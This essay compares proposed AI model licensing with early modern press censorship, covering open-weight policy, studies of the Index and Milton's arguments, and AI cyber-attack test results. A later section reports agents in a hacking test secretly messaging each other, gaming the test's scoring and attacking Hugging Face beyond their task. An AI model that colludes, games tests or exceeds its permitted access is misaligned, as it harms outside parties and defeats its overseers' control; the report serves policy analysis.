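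Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous abilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for war or repression, and he pointed out that it could keep those models secret. He also worries about criminals, but they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so barring those businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't help. He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

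He rejected the signatories' claim that wide access favours defenders. He thinks that in biology a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, published on Techdirt, Masnick (2026) accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. He considers distillation a form of learning from someone else's work, and finds the complaint hypocritical from a company that trained its own models on pirated books. He also doubts the story about Kimi K3, because Fable 5 had been available only briefly. His larger worry is that open models will become basic infrastructure, as the free operating system Linux did, and that restrictions would leave Americans building on foreign ones.

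Masnick is right that Amodei's conditions could amount to a ban, since almost no powerful open-weight model today would pass a test that required permanent safeguards. Amodei hopes that new training methods will change this. He says that tests should be used to determine whether open models are riskier, but somebody has to choose the pass mark.

### Should the government test open models too?

The signatories seem to have got more than they asked for. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models altogether. MacCarthy opposes banning them as a class but thinks this exemption makes no sense. He gives the example of Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model that got onto the internet during a test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the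 weights of version 1.2, and it would be strange if doing so exempted the newer model from review.

Critics often object that testing an open model is a waste of time, because users can strip out its safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or distilling them into new ones. This is only partly convincing, since a company that runs its own model can close a suspicious customer's account. A better answer is to test open models with the safeguards removed. Officials would then learn what a criminal could do with the model, which they need to know before anyone publishes it.

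MacCarthy accepts that a review needs some power to ban the models that fail. He argues that most people get open weights from platforms such as Hugging Face, or use them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach all of these companies. The OpenRouter figures support his argument, because developers there use models on other people's servers. He compares a ban to gun control, which can work even though some criminals still get guns. But somebody who gets hold of a model's weights can copy them for everyone who asks, which nobody can do with a smuggled gun.

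### Does evasion make a national licence useless?

Some people argue that foreign models are free to download, so an American licence would restrict only Americans who obey the law. The Next Web observed that Anthropic made much the same argument in June against the order to cut off Fable 5, a month before the signatories used it against restricting open weights.

The argument was stronger for books. An English author whose book the licenser refused could send the manuscript to Amsterdam, and readers would eventually get the same book. A Chinese company can't publish a model that an American company has kept to itself unless somebody steals the weights, so it has to build its own.

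In Raschka's figures, the first open-weight model that clearly beat Fable 5's general score was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its weights came out on 4 November, 148 days after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. As a rough estimate, then, foreigners might have gone without a model of that general standard for about five months if the Commerce Department had never lifted its restriction.

The wait could have been longer, because Chinese companies seem to learn a good deal from American models. Amodei thinks distillation can bring them within a few months of the frontier but not past it. If so, a licence requirement that kept an American model off the market would also keep it from the companies that want to copy it. But if a Chinese company took the lead, the requirement would delay only American companies.

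In another respect, border controls are less useful against AI than they were against books. England's rulers had some reason to search ships, because they feared the effect of foreign books on English readers. But a hacker in another country can use an open-weight model against an American hospital without bringing the model into the United States. An American ban would mainly restrict people who had no plans to attack the hospital.

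The cost of running a large model keeps some people out. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the newsletter Interconnects. If each takes up half a byte, they fill 1.4 terabytes, or 1,400 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so merely loading the model takes

1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5,

or 18 chips, which would cost about $540,000 at $30,000 each. A bored teenager can't afford that, but a government can, and a criminal gang could rent the chips for a few days. Renting at least leaves a customer record with the cloud company, which gives investigators somewhere to start. This protection will weaken as smaller models catch up.

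Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so a review after release would come too late to prevent the model's spread. That is a good reason to review American open-weight models before release, even if the review does nothing about Chinese ones.

Governments would have to agree on rules to cover foreign models. Amodei says that testing must be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons because an epidemic would threaten it too. MacCarthy wants the United States to make safety tests a condition of selling any model to Americans, which would give it something to bargain with. A narrow agreement on biological weapons looks most likely. China has no reason to want a stranger to make a pathogen, but its companies gain customers by publishing models close to the frontier, much as Avignon's printers gained from selling to the French. An agreement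 that stopped Chinese companies from publishing good programming models would take away their business, and they would probably find ways around it.

### When a book or a model arrives late

For some publications, a delay was nearly as effective as a ban. A newspaper that attacked the king's brother was most useful to the opposition while Parliament was still arguing over the succession, and a copy that arrived a year later could do little. A work of theology lost much less of its influence if it was delayed, so a censor who wanted to keep its ideas out of England for good had still failed if it arrived late.

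With AI, the value of a delay depends on how quickly people can prepare. Software companies can use the time to fix flaws before attackers get a model that finds them. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says a single Firefox release fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. But he also reports that by late May Anthropic had told 281 open-source projects about 1,596 flaws, and the projects had patched only 97 (about 6%). Many of these projects have few staff, so five months might not be enough for them without extra money and people.

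Krikorian grants that export controls can provide "friction and time" but says that this isn't safety. More than 80 security experts similarly complained that the June order had taken useful tools away from defenders while leaving the danger in place. A delay helps most if defenders get the new model before attackers do. Project Glasswing tried to arrange this, but the June order worked against it by cutting off Anthropic's partners as well as the public.

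A delay of a few months would help much less against an engineered virus. If a defence takes two years to build, a five-month delay allows time for about a fifth of the work, and the instructions for making the virus will be just as dangerous when they become available. In that case, a licence that only delays the model has mostly failed, unless governments use the time to agree that nobody will publish such a model at all.

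## How well print censorship worked and what it cost

A delay helps only if the censor actually achieves one, and for England this is surprisingly hard to measure.

### English licences, prosecutions and newspapers

Only about 3% of the entries in the Stationers' register for 1557 to 1571 mention an official licence. The register contains no evidence that anyone from Church or state had read the other works. Enforcement was stricter a century later but still inconsistent. John Darby, for example, kept printing for years after officials planned to indict him.

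D. F. McKenzie, a leading historian of the London book trade, thought that fear of the courts had almost no effect on the trade's economy, because so few of the surviving titles appear in official records of complaint or prosecution. That evidence doesn't quite support so strong a conclusion, since much of what London printed was almanacs, schoolbooks and conventional sermons, which no licenser would have refused. Prosecutions would also be rare if printers were frightened enough to turn dangerous manuscripts away. Measuring that deterrent effect would require knowing what share of risky manuscripts reached print, and nobody has a list of the ones that didn't.

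Licensing AI models could produce equally misleading figures. China's count of accepted AI services, for example, doesn't show which services companies changed, delayed or dropped before applying. An agency could get better figures by recording every application, including withdrawn ones, and how each model changed between submission and release.

Newspapers give the clearest sign that English licensing limited what was published. While the Act was in force, the government's *London Gazette* was almost the only regular newspaper. The Crown closed most of the rivals that appeared in 1679. After the Act lapsed for the last time in May 1695, three lasting competitors (the *Flying Post*, the *Post Boy* and the *Post Man*) started in London that year. The first English daily followed in 1702.

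But demand was also rising. The dispute over the succession had made people eager for news in 1679. In 1695 the country was at war with France, and a new law required an election at least every three years. Some of the growth would probably have happened under licensing too, if the licenser had allowed it.

Scholarly books show no such jump. *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) counts the published scholars at universities and academies across Europe. In Britain and Ireland the number rose from 174 in 1540–1609 to 372 in 1610–79 and 958 in 1680–1749. The median number of publications per scholar rose from 146 to 210, then fell to 137. British scholarship therefore grew quickly under licensing, and the typical scholar published less after it ended. An AI industry could likewise grow while a licence did real damage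 to one part of it, so total output would be a poor test of the licence's effects. A better test would compare the kinds of model that need a licence with similar kinds that don't.

### What happened to authors on the Index

Economists have measured Catholic censorship more carefully. The Index mostly condemned books already in print, so their results apply better to bans on named works than to a licence that every new book needs.

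In *Freedom of the Press?*, Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021) matched the 2,118 authors on the sixteenth-century lists of banned books with a catalogue of about 710,000 European editions printed up to 1650. Listed authors accounted for 13.5% of the editions. Paris, Venice and other places issued their own lists, so the economists studied each list separately, using cities within 500 km of where it appeared. They compared the change in how often printers there published the listed authors after the ban with the change for other authors. This removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a slump in the whole trade.

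Before the Paris list of 1544, a listed author had a 2.3% chance of appearing in print in a given city in a given decade. Afterwards the chance fell by 1.5 percentage points relative to other authors, or

1.5 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 65%.

In a 2023 seminar draft, Becker and colleagues report the same 1.5-point drop as a fall of 23%, which implies a much higher starting rate. Both versions are working drafts, and the size of the effect is still uncertain. In both, printers published listed authors less, and the effect was generally larger inside the territory of whoever issued the list. This evidence suggests that an American ban on named models would mostly change what American companies offer. Researchers could test this by counting releases at a given level of ability in each country before and after the ban.

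The Spanish and Portuguese lists of banned books had little or no measurable effect. In Spain, the Inquisition had been prosecuting authors and printers long before the first Spanish list in 1551, so there was almost nothing left to suppress. Similarly, if AI companies were already holding back models for fear of the government, a new licensing law would seem to change nothing, even if official pressure had already greatly affected what they released.

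The study has two main weaknesses. It treats every work by a listed author as banned, although about a third of these authors were listed only for particular works. It also counts what printers produced, not what people read, so if a French reader switched from a Paris edition to a smuggled one, censorship would appear to have worked.

Printers in the Venice region published fewer of the listed authors within ten years of the Venetian list of 1549, even though the government never enforced the list because the city's publishers fought it. Those authors may have been losing popularity anyway, or printers may have avoided them because they knew officials disapproved, much as OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in 2026 when officials asked. If so, an informal list can suppress books while leaving publishers nothing to challenge in court.

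### Venetian publishers after 1559

In *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, Comino, Galasso and Graziano (2024) followed 27 family firms that published in Venice both before 1540 and after 1575. Eighteen of them had published at least one book between 1520 and 1547 that a later list condemned. Venice first enforced a list seriously in 1559, under pressure from the Pope. From then on, each of the eighteen published on average 6.6 fewer editions a year than the output of the nine firms without a condemned book would predict, a fall of about half.

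That figure exaggerates the loss to readers, because the nine unexposed firms were gaining at the same time. Comino and colleagues also compared both groups with twenty German and Swiss firms in cities without such a list. On this comparison, an exposed firm lost about three editions a year and an unexposed one gained about three. The net loss for the 27 firms was therefore around

18 × 3 − 9 × 3 = 27 editions a year,

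or roughly a tenth of the 250 or more that Venice produced in most years. Much of the apparent suppression was business moving from one publisher to another.

The exposed firms lost far more than their banned titles, which had made up about 3.5% of their output. Firms with one condemned book did about as badly as firms with many. Comino and colleagues suggest three reasons: nobody could predict what the next list would include, authors and customers avoided publishers with a bad reputation, and a firm that knew how to sell Italian poetry couldn't easily switch to another kind of book. Output fell most sharply in Italian-language fiction, poetry and drama, although the censors had first targeted Protestant theology.

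The comparison may be flawed because firms that published more books were more likely to have published one that Rome later condemned. The exposed group therefore contains many of the biggest firms, which may have had more room to decline. The two groups followed similar trends before 1559, which counts against this explanation, but the comparison group has only nine firms. Italy was also going through a religious revival, and some readers may have wanted fewer bawdy stories anyway.

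If the Venetian result holds for AI, a company refused a license for one model would also lose sales of its harmless ones. Anthropic is an early test, because the government restricted two of its models in June 2026. Its revenue was still growing very fast in August, so any lasting stigma was probably small. A better test would compare spending on Anthropic's older, unrestricted models with spending on similar models from other companies.

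Censorship in Venice displaced the leading publishers, whereas Dickinson expects laws written for a new technology to entrench the leading firms. The three largest publishers of 1537–46 were all exposed to censorship. By 1578–87, after more than ten years of enforcement, the top three were all unexposed firms. The number of new firms opening each year rose from 5.5 to seven after 1559, but the increase consisted of firms that lasted less than three years. Venice had no publishers' guild until 1604, so its big publishers didn't help run the system the way the Stationers' Company did in London. The risk that licensing will protect incumbents may therefore depend on how much they help write and enforce the rules.

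### What the censors achieved

The Church had some success suppressing books in Venice. Once a book was on its 1559 list of banned books, new editions became much rarer. Giovanni Battista Gelli's *I Capricci del Bottaio*, for example, came out there in the early 1550s, but no later Venetian edition is known. Publishers who reissued a banned book often announced that it had been carefully corrected.

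Banned books began to circulate in Venice again during the seventeenth century, and its publishers eventually resumed printing them. By then, people widely accepted that full censorship was no longer possible, as Cairns (2022) recounts in *The Index of Prohibited Books makes a fine reading list*. Still, the Church had kept many books off Italy's most important presses for decades. That may have been enough if it mainly wanted to stop Protestantism from taking hold in Italy.

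A model licence is unlikely to cause a delay of decades, because the delays the Church achieved depended partly on slow presses and expensive transport. One could measure the delay for AI by recording when a licence first held back a given ability and when anyone could get that ability from another source.

### The missing Italian books

Blasutto and de la Croix also give the most dramatic estimate of the harm censorship did. They identified 2,944 published scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750 and counted each one's publications in modern library catalogues. The median fell from 93 publications per scholar in 1470–1539 to 27 in 1680–1749, while the European median hardly changed. The scholars whom the Church censored at first had many more publications than the others, but the gap narrowed over time.

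To find out how much of this decline was due to the Index, they built a model in which each generation learns from the books of the one before. Books are either conformist or non-conformist, and printers choose which kind to produce. If *m* is the non-conformist share in one generation and the censor removes a fraction *β* of those books, the share in the next generation is

(1 − β)m² ÷ [(1 − β)m² + (1 − m)²].

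The squares mean that the stronger kind tends to get stronger, because it gives the next generation more to build on. Without a censor, the tipping point is 50%. Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that the Church removed 18% of non-conformist books, which moves the tipping point to

1 ÷ (2 − 0.18) ≈ 55%.

The estimated non-conformist share in Italy was 52% in 1470–1539, just high enough to grow without censorship but just too low to avoid shrinking under it. In the model, the share falls to 29% by 1680–1749 with censorship and rises to 62% without it.

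They conclude that the average log of publications per scholar would have been 43% higher without censorship. This is a percentage of a logarithm, so the loss it implies is far larger than it sounds. The average rises from 4.2 to 6.0, and

e^(6.0 − 4.2) ≈ 6,

which means that a typical scholar would have had about six times as many publications.

That is hard to believe of a system that removed fewer than one in five of the books the Church disliked. The result relies heavily on the 52% starting share of non-conformist writing, which comes from the model because the data show only how many scholars the Church censored. At 48%, non-conformist writing would have declined without any censorship, and at 58% it would have kept growing despite the censor. Different versions of the model give losses between 27% and 59%, and in an earlier draft Blasutto and de la Croix (2022) put the figure at 34%.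 Italy also suffered from plague, war and the loss of trade to Atlantic ports. Their separate estimate for the fall in Italian incomes is much smaller, at 12%, but it can't account for everything that went wrong.

With censorship set to zero, the model also matched the trend for British scholars fairly well. But England licensed books for much of this period, so either English licensing had little effect on scholars or the match is partly luck.

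The mechanism may still matter for AI, because researchers build on each other's models as scholars built on each other's books. A rule that stopped a fifth of open-weight releases might eventually shrink open research by much more than a fifth. One could check this by counting the new models and papers that build on open weights each year, and by tracking whether researchers move to companies that keep their weights private.

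### Authors who censored themselves

Roughly half of the loss in that model comes from talented people moving to safer subjects. It is hard to prove that censorship caused any single move. Blasutto and de la Croix mention Michelangelo Ricci, a capable Roman mathematician who gave up mathematics for church law, but he later became a cardinal, so ambition explains the change at least as well as fear.

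Descartes was living in the Dutch Republic, beyond the Church's reach, when he learned in 1633 that Rome had condemned Galileo. He withheld *The World*, a treatise in which the earth moves, and it was published only in 1664, after his death. Because no censor had seen the manuscript, a count of banned books would miss this 31-year delay.

*Science Under Inquisition*, by Dewitte, Drago and colleagues, looks for the same effect in whole populations. It finds that notable people born in states under the Roman Inquisition became less likely to take up science after the Inquisition was created in 1542, and it attributes this mainly to deterrence. But the Inquisition could imprison and even execute people, while an AI developer risks a fine or the loss of a product, so we can learn little from this about how researchers would react to a licensing office.

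Self-censorship should be easier to study in AI than in print. A regulator could require companies to register large training runs in advance and then ask why they cancelled some. Independent researchers could survey AI scientists about projects they had dropped and compare the answers with a survey taken before the law. They would need the earlier survey because companies also hold models back for other reasons. Anthropic, for example, limited access to its first Mythos model before the government had asked it to.

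Some of this self-censorship would be intended. If a company gives up a model that designs pathogens, the law has worked. The law does harm if a company drops a similar but harmless project, such as a vaccine model, because its lawyers can't tell whether it would get a licence.

### Harmless books, delayed or lost

The Index banned many harmless books. According to the historians Becker and colleagues follow, the Roman list of 1559 condemned about a thousand writings, and more than half of them contained nothing against religion but were listed because their authors had left the Catholic faith. Other books, according to Comino and colleagues, were condemned over a single doubtful word. Publishers could sometimes sell a corrected version, but correction was slow and nobody could predict how long it would take. When Rome ordered the burning of the Talmud in 1553, Venice complied, and its important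 Hebrew printing trade disappeared for at least a decade.

One reason for the errors was that the censors had far too much to read. According to a New York Review of Books review of Robin Vose's history of the Index, by the end of the sixteenth century the censors were copying titles from the Frankfurt book fair catalogue without looking at the books.

AI testers would have far fewer items to examine, but even careful testing can refuse mostly harmless models when dangerous ones are rare. Suppose that 2 models in 100 are really dangerous. A test catches both of them and wrongly fails 5% of the other 98, which is about five models. Then

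5 ÷ (5 + 2) ≈ 71%

of the refused models are harmless. A regulator could estimate its own rate by giving a random sample of refused models to a second team that doesn't know the first result. It should also publish how long harmless models waited for approval.

### Lists that advertised the books on them

A public list of banned books shows readers what to look for. Thomas James, the first librarian of the Bodleian Library in Oxford, used the Catholic Index as a guide to which books a Protestant library should buy, and published his own version of it in 1627. Cairns's headline jokingly makes the same point about Milton, Voltaire and Kant.

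Becker and colleagues mostly find that printers published less of an author's work after the Church listed him, so these stories of bans advertising books don't show that bans usually backfired. The advertising probably worked best where the Church had no power, as in Oxford.

Cities that defied the lists may also have attracted more notable people. In the 2023 draft, a city that printed 1% more banned books attracted about 0.04% more of them in the following decade. *The unintended consequences of censorship* (2022), a short summary by Becker and colleagues, presents this as a loss of creative people for the Church. The evidence is only a correlation, and a lively university town might attract both bold printers and famous scholars. The 2021 paper also linked banned books to faster city growth, but the later draft omits that analysis. The comparable questions for AI are whether researchers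 leave a country after it starts licensing, and whether those who leave work on the models it restricted.

A ban on an open-weight model could easily publicize it. One could test this by comparing downloads of the banned model in the weeks after the ban with downloads of a similar model that the government hadn't named. If the weights are still secret, ordinary users can't download the model, but thieves learn from the publicity which company to steal the weights from.

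### Two complaints with different remedies

Critics of press licensing often say both that it failed to stop dangerous books and that it crippled intellectual life. Someone designing an AI licence needs to know which complaint is more serious.

If dangerous models would get out despite licensing, governments could improve its coverage by checking models earlier, while they are still on the developer's servers, or by reaching agreements with other countries. If they can do neither, the licence may not be worth having. If the main problem is that licensing hinders harmless work, the remedies are to define danger more narrowly, set a deadline for each decision, give written reasons and allow appeals.

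These remedies can work against each other. Stricter enforcement of the 1559 list would have kept out more Protestant theology but destroyed more books that had nothing to do with religion. A shorter list would have spared those books and left inspectors more time for the ones the Church really feared. An AI regulator would face the same choice each time it set a pass mark, and to choose sensibly it would need separate counts of the dangerous models it missed and the harmless ones it stopped.

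## Dangerous ideas and dangerous capabilities

A licensing requirement that blocks many harmless models is worth having only if the dangerous ones are dangerous enough. In *Areopagitica*, Milton argued that the harm books do never justifies licensing them, because of how they cause it. His argument is still the best one against licensing ideas, but parts of it don't apply to something that can act.

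### Milton's argument

Milton addressed *Areopagitica* to the Parliament that had restored licensing the year before, and he published it in November 1644 without a licence. Its main argument goes roughly like this:

1. A book can do harm only through a reader, who judges it and chooses what to do.
2. Other writers can answer a false book, and in open debate the truth wins.
3. People who have met error and rejected it understand the truth better than people who have never met it.
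4. No licenser can reliably separate good books from bad ones.
5. So Parliament should let people publish first and punish harmful books afterwards.

To support the first premise, Milton compares books to food. He says that a sick stomach gets little good even from wholesome meat, and that God leaves every adult to choose a diet for body and mind. He distinguishes actions that "enter into a man", such as reading, from those that "issue out of him", and thinks the first kind can't corrupt anyone by itself.

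Milton stated the second premise in his most famous line, "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" He would rather have an opponent publish than go privately from house to house, since anyone can read and refute a printed argument. But he also mentions the theologian Arminius, who read an anonymous discourse in order to refute it and came to agree with it. Milton thought the discourse was wrong, so by his own account false arguments sometimes persuade their readers.

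The third premise doesn't require truth to win every time. Milton calls a man who believes something true only because his pastor told him so "a heretic in the truth". For the fourth premise, he argues that good and evil grow up so closely together that licensers would need "the grace of infallibility" to sort them. A new truth often looks stranger at first than many errors, so a licenser who approves only accepted opinions is especially likely to reject it.

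In 1859 the philosopher John Stuart Mill generalized that point, arguing that anyone who silences an opinion because he is sure it is false treats his own certainty as absolute. Mill considered the objection that governments can also be wrong about taxes and wars, but still have to act. He replied that we may act on a belief when everyone has been free to attack it and nobody has refuted it. A censor removes the best reason for trusting his own judgement by taking away that freedom.

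Mill did set a limit. A newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the police may punish a man who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The opinion is the same in both cases, but the mob could act before anyone has time to answer.

### What Milton would not tolerate

Milton wanted Parliament to tolerate "neighbouring differences, or rather indifferences", by which he meant mostly disagreements among Protestants. He excluded "popery, and open superstition" and anything absolutely impious or evil. He described without complaint how Athenian judges burned the books of Protagoras and banished him for doubting whether the gods existed. He recommended the fire and the executioner for mischievous or libellous books already published.

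Dobranski's *Principle and Politics* examines the tension between Milton's broad appeals for liberty and the circumstances he was responding to. Opponents of AI licensing can fairly cite Milton against requiring approval in advance, but he didn't think that every publication was harmless or that authors should escape punishment.

Milton's reason for excluding Catholics from toleration had little to do with his four premises. He thought Catholicism would destroy every other religion and every government that stood in its way. In modern terms, he was worried about a capability, because he judged Catholicism by what its followers would do with power.

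### A tract, a weapon recipe and a cyberattack

Milton's premises apply well to a tract that denies the Trinity. The tract has no effect until it persuades somebody, theologians can reply to it, and their replies may teach believers why they believe. A licenser who is sure the tract is wrong could be mistaken. Even if the tract misleads a reader, his friends have years to argue with him.

Milton's argument is harder to apply to printed instructions for a weapon. Early modern printers published some, including Vannoccio Biringuccio's handbook on metalworking (Venice, 1540), which explained how to make gunpowder and cast cannon. Milton compared bad books to bad meat, which makes the eater ill. A reader of weapon instructions still chooses what to do, but a bad choice mostly hurts people who have never read them.

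The second premise fails because correct instructions contain no error to refute, and they become more dangerous as they become more accurate. The third partly holds, since engineers who understand a weapon can build better defences against it. The fourth is weaker than it was for heresy, because an official can recognise a bomb recipe without settling any deep question, although much of the same chemistry is useful to farmers. The American government relied on a similar distinction in 1979, when it tried to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb.

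Milton came closest to discussing dangerous capabilities when he wrote about St Paul's converts, who burned their books of magic at Ephesus. He argued that they burned their own books voluntarily, without a magistrate's order, and that someone else might have read the same books usefully. His argument is good for books of spells because spells don't work, but it is less reassuring for dangerous instructions that work.

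Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers. The criminal makes one decision, and the model carries out dozens of steps that would once have required a skilled accomplice, who might have refused. Milton's first premise applies only to the criminal's decision, and it doesn't apply at all if nobody asked for the attack.

No one can refute a break-in, either. The closest equivalent to a reply is fixing the software before the attack. The third premise has a better parallel, because companies do learn from attacks, including ones they stage against themselves.

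The fourth premise has two parts. A tester only has to decide whether an attack succeeded, not whether the model's output is true, so the job requires much less wisdom than licensing theology did. But people use the same skill to find a flaw whether they intend to repair it or exploit it, so Milton's remark about good and evil growing up together applies to computer security at least as well as to theology.

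His conclusion also assumes that people can safely wait. Samuel Johnson objected in the eighteenth century that leaving the press free because we can punish authors later is like sleeping with the doors unbolted because the law can hang a thief. The comparison was unfair to most books, which do no immediate harm. It fits a model that can break into computers overnight much better, particularly if the model's weights are public and nobody can recall them.

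### What models have done in tests

Howard argued in 2023 that models "don't do anything themselves" because they only calculate numbers. He concluded that developing a model couldn't be harmful, and that harm becomes possible only when somebody connects it to a system that can act. This reasonably described most chatbots at the time, but companies now routinely connect models to tools, and several groups have measured the results.

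Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped to test Kimi K3, has a test called The Last Ones, in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginners' exercises.

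A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts. In three of ten attempts, it also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had completed. In later runs, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 nearly completed the 32-step attack, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

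A long attack can go from nearly impossible to likely rather suddenly. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, which is only roughly true, a model that finishes three times in ten would need a success rate per step of

0.3^(1/32) ≈ 96.3%.

A model would need 98.4% to finish such an attack six times in ten. A regulator who writes no rules until models start finishing these attacks may therefore have little time left.

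Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely, since three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 11% and 60%. More importantly, a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms on the undefended network. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access.

The consulting firm Booz Allen tested models on a defended network. It judged their progress from traffic records and security logs rather than from what the models reported, and only Claude Mythos reached the end. But The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the ranking no longer held once the models were given cheap extra software, which the firm had deliberately left out of its test. An official who tests only a model on its own could therefore misjudge what a criminal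 can do with it.

Test results also depend on how much the testers spend on compute, so a richer attacker could do better. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time the testers multiplied the compute a model could use during the attack by the same factor, the model got further by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off.

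Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw it already knows about. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. Epoch AI was much less sure about the model's ability to find new flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

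Real criminals were slower to change. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, written before July, found that they mostly used AI to speed up existing methods. AI was not yet producing new kinds of malware, or attacks on previously unknown flaws, at scale. So up to that point, people still made most of the important decisions in most attacks.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company without anyone asking them to. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of them through a hacking test called ExploitGym. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the test's designers told Epoch AI that between 30% and 40% probably have no solution of the required kind. Many agents given impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat.

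METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and reasoned. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but around 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were looking for information about how the test was scored so that they could fake a pass, and in particular get around a check on how they had obtained their answers, although OpenAI had never set up such a check.

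When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Early on 11 July, an agent found the first way in, and by that afternoon the agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

Milton's first premise does not apply to the Hugging Face break-in, because no reader was persuaded and no person chose to attack. As Howard could point out, the break-in still counts as use of a model, because OpenAI had connected the agents to tools. But that use was a safety test, and nobody can learn what a model can do without running it. A rule about what customers do with finished models would not have covered the break-in, and a release licence probably would not have either, because the model mainly responsible was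 internal.

The investigation has weaknesses. The researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI tools that METR describes as often unreliable. They couldn't question the main model, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure. These weaknesses cast little doubt on the basic facts, since Hugging Face had its own evidence that somebody had broken in.

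### The censors feared catastrophe too

Early modern censors would have recognised the argument that some harms are so great that authorities should not wait for them to happen. Thomas Aquinas had taught that if rulers may execute people who forge money, they have even more reason to execute heretics, who corrupt the faith that gives life to the soul. To a bishop who believed this, a heretical book could cause endless suffering, and delaying a book or annoying its author hardly mattered in comparison.

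The political fear was just as serious. English press controls collapsed in 1641 and civil war broke out the next year. By the usual estimates, the civil wars killed a larger share of England's people than the First World War did. The ministers of Charles II blamed the press for part of this, with some reason. Milton drew the opposite lesson from his own experience and argued that suppressing sects gave them a reputation and multiplied them. Neither side could test its view by rerunning the 1640s under different rules.

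A sincere fear of catastrophe is not enough to distinguish an AI regulator from a bishop who licensed books. Milton sincerely feared that Catholics would abolish other religions in England, but he was wrong. English Catholics eventually got the vote, and other religions survived.

Dangerous capabilities differ from dangerous ideas in that some claims about them can be tested. Mythos Preview could have failed AISI's simulation, as earlier models had, and it did fail the industrial simulation at first. Other people can repeat the test or build a harder one. Officials who claim that a model can break into a weakly defended network therefore have test results as evidence, whereas press licensers had no way to test whether a heretical tract harmed a reader's soul.

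There is less evidence for the next step, which is to predict from a model's capabilities how much harm its release would cause. Epoch AI notes that sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks and was released without a disaster. But some of these comparisons used a weaker, early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. Officials who forecast the social effects of a release are in much the same position as Charles's ministers, though they have better data.

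There is little direct evidence that AI could cause human extinction. The Hugging Face attack makes it harder to believe that AI agents will stay within their limits just because somebody has set them. But the agents were trying to get a better test score, and METR wasn't asked to find out whether they would have done something far more harmful in other circumstances. Nobody has observed most of the steps between that attack and extinction, so people who fear extinction have to argue from trends, smaller incidents and theory.

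That is still better than the bishop's position, because parts of the argument can fail. If later agents reliably respected their limits even when cheating would pay, the fear ought to shrink. The arithmetic is different too, at least if we count only people alive now. If a book has a probability *p* of causing infinite suffering, the expected loss is

*p* × ∞ = ∞

for any *p* above zero, so no realistic evidence could ever persuade the bishop to relax. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. At a probability of one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, and at one in ten it is 800 million. Evidence that moves the probability from one figure to the other should change the policy completely.

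But some people also count everyone who might live in the future. That number is so large that even a tiny risk seems to justify almost any restriction, and their reasoning starts to resemble the bishop's. An official who relies on it should have to state in advance what evidence would lead to approval.

In his reply about fallibility, Mill thought that people could act on a belief as long as others were free to disprove it. When the government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic could respond by giving the same task to eight other models, because it had access to them. If officials had restricted every model of that ability, outsiders would have had no way to check the government's claim. To meet Mill's standard, a licensing office should therefore also let independent researchers test the models it refuses, under whatever security the danger requires.

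### Giving defenders the model

Refusing to license a model can also do harm, because it may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Howard suggests using AI to find the places where an attacker could do serious damage, such as a small DNA printer that could make part of a pathogen, and then securing them. He argues that AI can't exploit a weak point it can't find. He would also require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, with safety checks in advance for some connections. Howard therefore accepts a limited form of approval before use, as long as it applies to the laboratory or the power station and not to the model.

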